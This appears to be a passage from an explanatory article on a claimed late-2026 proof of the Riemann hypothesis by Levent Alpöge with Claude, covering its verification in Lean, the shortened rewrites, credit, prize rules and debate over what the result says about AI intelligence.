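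Bernhard Riemann connected the size of these misses to a function called zeta. It takes a point on a plane and returns another point, and its *zeros* are the points where it returns zero. Some of them, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are well understood. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line. Computers had confirmed this for the first ten trillion, but there are infinitely many, and one zero off the line would make the hypothesis false.

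If the hypothesis is true, a known theorem limits the formula's error to √x × ln(x)/(8π) for primes up to x. At a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,262. At 10^24, the limit is about 2.2 trillion among some 1.8 × 10^22 primes, or roughly one in eight billion. Number theorists have proved many other results that assume the hypothesis or a broader version of it.

### What the checkers checked

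On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved both the hypothesis and a generalised version. He didn't publish a paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of *Lean*, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof. A small program called the kernel then confirms that every step follows from basic axioms or from results it has already checked. Unlike a language model, the kernel applies fixed rules and makes no guesses, so using it to check a computer's proof is not circular, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that it may sound so.

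The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a large library of mathematics written in it, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had to check the statement separately because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem at the end of a file is the one people care about. As the Erdős problem with the missing condition shows, a valid proof may settle an easier question than the one intended.

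Here the statement came from Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the proof used this statement, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

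Lean also lets an author add an unproved assumption, so a dishonest or careless author could assume the hypothesis instead of proving it. Sutherland found only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses in the proof. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error and ran checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean's kernel. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

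According to Mint (2026), two of the checkers used in the certification come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also worked from an inert export, because Lean source files can contain code that runs on the checker's machine. Some of Sutherland's additional checks were still running on 22 November, according to iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and found no errors.

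A self-described physics graduate student claimed that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that experts think the proof has held up. For the claim to be right, either Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis would have to be wrong or several independently written checkers would have to share a fault. Both are possible but very unlikely.

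### A shorter proof and an undecided prize

The note included a joke that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers reported the number as fact. Alpöge later apologised. The code was in fact bloated, but volunteers who tried to trim it found that deleting unused parts would remove only about 8% of it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions of the proof. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, over 99.5% fewer than the original. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the Lean code under human direction. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across it, then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein had finished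 checking the compact version by 26 November.

A short proof can pass a computer check and still be impossible for a person to follow. When Sernau published his versions, no mathematician had read them through. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

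To award the prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. As of December, no journal had published a full account. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the money, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His hesitation concerns credit and procedure, and he called the announcement one of "historic significance".

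### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof builds on a method from 1969, when Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for function fields, a simpler setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones. If a mathematician can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every point of interest, there are at most ten of those points. Mathematicians use derivatives to check that the zeros are repeated. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians needed a substitute.

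In his note, extracted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had in mind a simplified problem that combined two different ideas, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. This led him and Claude to try a chain of *theta lifts*, transformations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, with each link representing one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of the size of the sum being studied, or about a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

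He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. His account affects how credit is divided between him and Claude, but not the computer checks. He works for Anthropic and announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation for it was false.

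Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that the announcement did not identify, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had trained it specially for mathematics. Anthropic also hasn't said how much compute the six weeks of work took. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on compute for problems of this kind. Even $50 million would be less than 0.3% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Developing the model presumably cost more than the six weeks of work.

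### Could the answer have been stored?

If a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis had existed, number theorists would have known about it, because hundreds of papers depend on the hypothesis and people have searched for a proof for 167 years. An obscure Erdős problem, by contrast, might have a forgotten solution in an old journal.

The only rival proof to emerge is unfinished. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 still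 has a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find possible problems in the draft. Masullo had shared the work privately for months, but Claude's argument is very unlikely to have come from it, because his approach is completely different from Alpöge's.

Lean could check repeated guesses, but the model, or Alpöge, had to recognise which valid steps were promising. Lean confirms only that a step is valid, not that it helps to complete the proof. "Every number equals itself", for example, is valid but doesn't help. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices with ten plausible options each. Guessing all of them blindly could take 10^1000 attempts. If a checker confirmed each correct choice along the way, 10,000 attempts would be enough, but Lean gives much less help than that.

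The model therefore can't have produced the proof by recalling a stored answer. It could still have drawn on a vast number of known theorems and techniques, as any number theorist does.

### Known techniques and new ideas

A weaker form of the pattern-matching view is that models only recombine methods people have invented. Much about the proof fits this. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are old, and one of the two ideas in Alpöge's simplified problem was known. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI's release. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, OpenAI announced that day that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and an important step towards it.

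The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in the same article, never expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime, and described the full proof as "several orders of magnitude more shocking". thezvi summarises the reaction of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, to the autumn's results as "HOLY SHIT" four times over. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, Aaronson now thinks for the first time that a solution to P versus NP, the central open question in his field, could be approaching. These reactions are good evidence that the work was hard, but they don't show what kind of thinking it required.

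It is better to use a standard stated beforehand. In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like this one because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". By that standard, a new combination is a major achievement. If carrying Stepanov's method over to whole numbers is mere recombination, then so is a great deal of the best human mathematics, and the criticism would apply to people as well as machines.

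It is still unclear whether the proof contains an idea that is new in a stronger sense. Understanding AI says the proof is too long and rough to judge yet. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that no human fully understood it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author didn't fully understand. His complaint is about how mathematicians should behave and doesn't bear on whether the proof is right, but the lack of understanding he describes explains why nobody can yet say how original it is.

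### From mathematics to general intelligence

A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a narrow system, although the comparison is usually a compliment. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

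Mathematics also suits reasoning training because Lean can check a proof of any length at almost no cost. Such training is harder to apply to work like wedding planning, where it can take months to find out whether the guests enjoyed themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, largely accepts this limit but expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include improving AI itself.

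Another reply uses a sceptic's own list. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote, in remarks that Willison quoted, that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed several obstacles to doing high-quality research without human help:

- handling long contexts
- planning over a long period
- staying consistent
- unclear rewards
- a lack of training data

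He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If so, overcoming them in mathematics should be some evidence that AI can overcome them elsewhere. But Lean provides clear rewards, and a model can generate its own training proofs, so the last two obstacles may remain in other fields. The first three are more general, and six weeks of work on one argument suggests progress on them, though Alpöge kept the work on course.

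It is hard to judge how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the partnership as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function. The later success could be due to a better model, Alpöge's choice of approach, OpenAI's October result, or all three. Alpöge also led the work on the Jacobian conjecture, so some of Anthropic's record may reflect his exceptional skill at guiding the model.

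Steering can't explain all of the results, because other people have had success too. OpenAI reports that after it upgraded its model, solutions to open problems came one after another in a single chat thread. An anonymous early-career mathematician, also in Planet Musings, reported solving so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that they could have released ten papers in a semester. These accounts are informal, but they make it less likely that the results depend on a few experts.

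Bridson thinks people should no longer underestimate AI's intellectual ability relative to their own, according to Globes, and he calls mathematics the canary in the coal mine for the rest of science. The evidence now supports him on difficult abstract reasoning. But the proof leaves open most of the question of whether Claude is generally intelligent, if the definition also requires lasting memory and the whole range of ordinary thinking. A much better test of that would be to give the same version of Claude a month of unfamiliar office work, without using Lean to check its answers or having Alpöge choose the direction.
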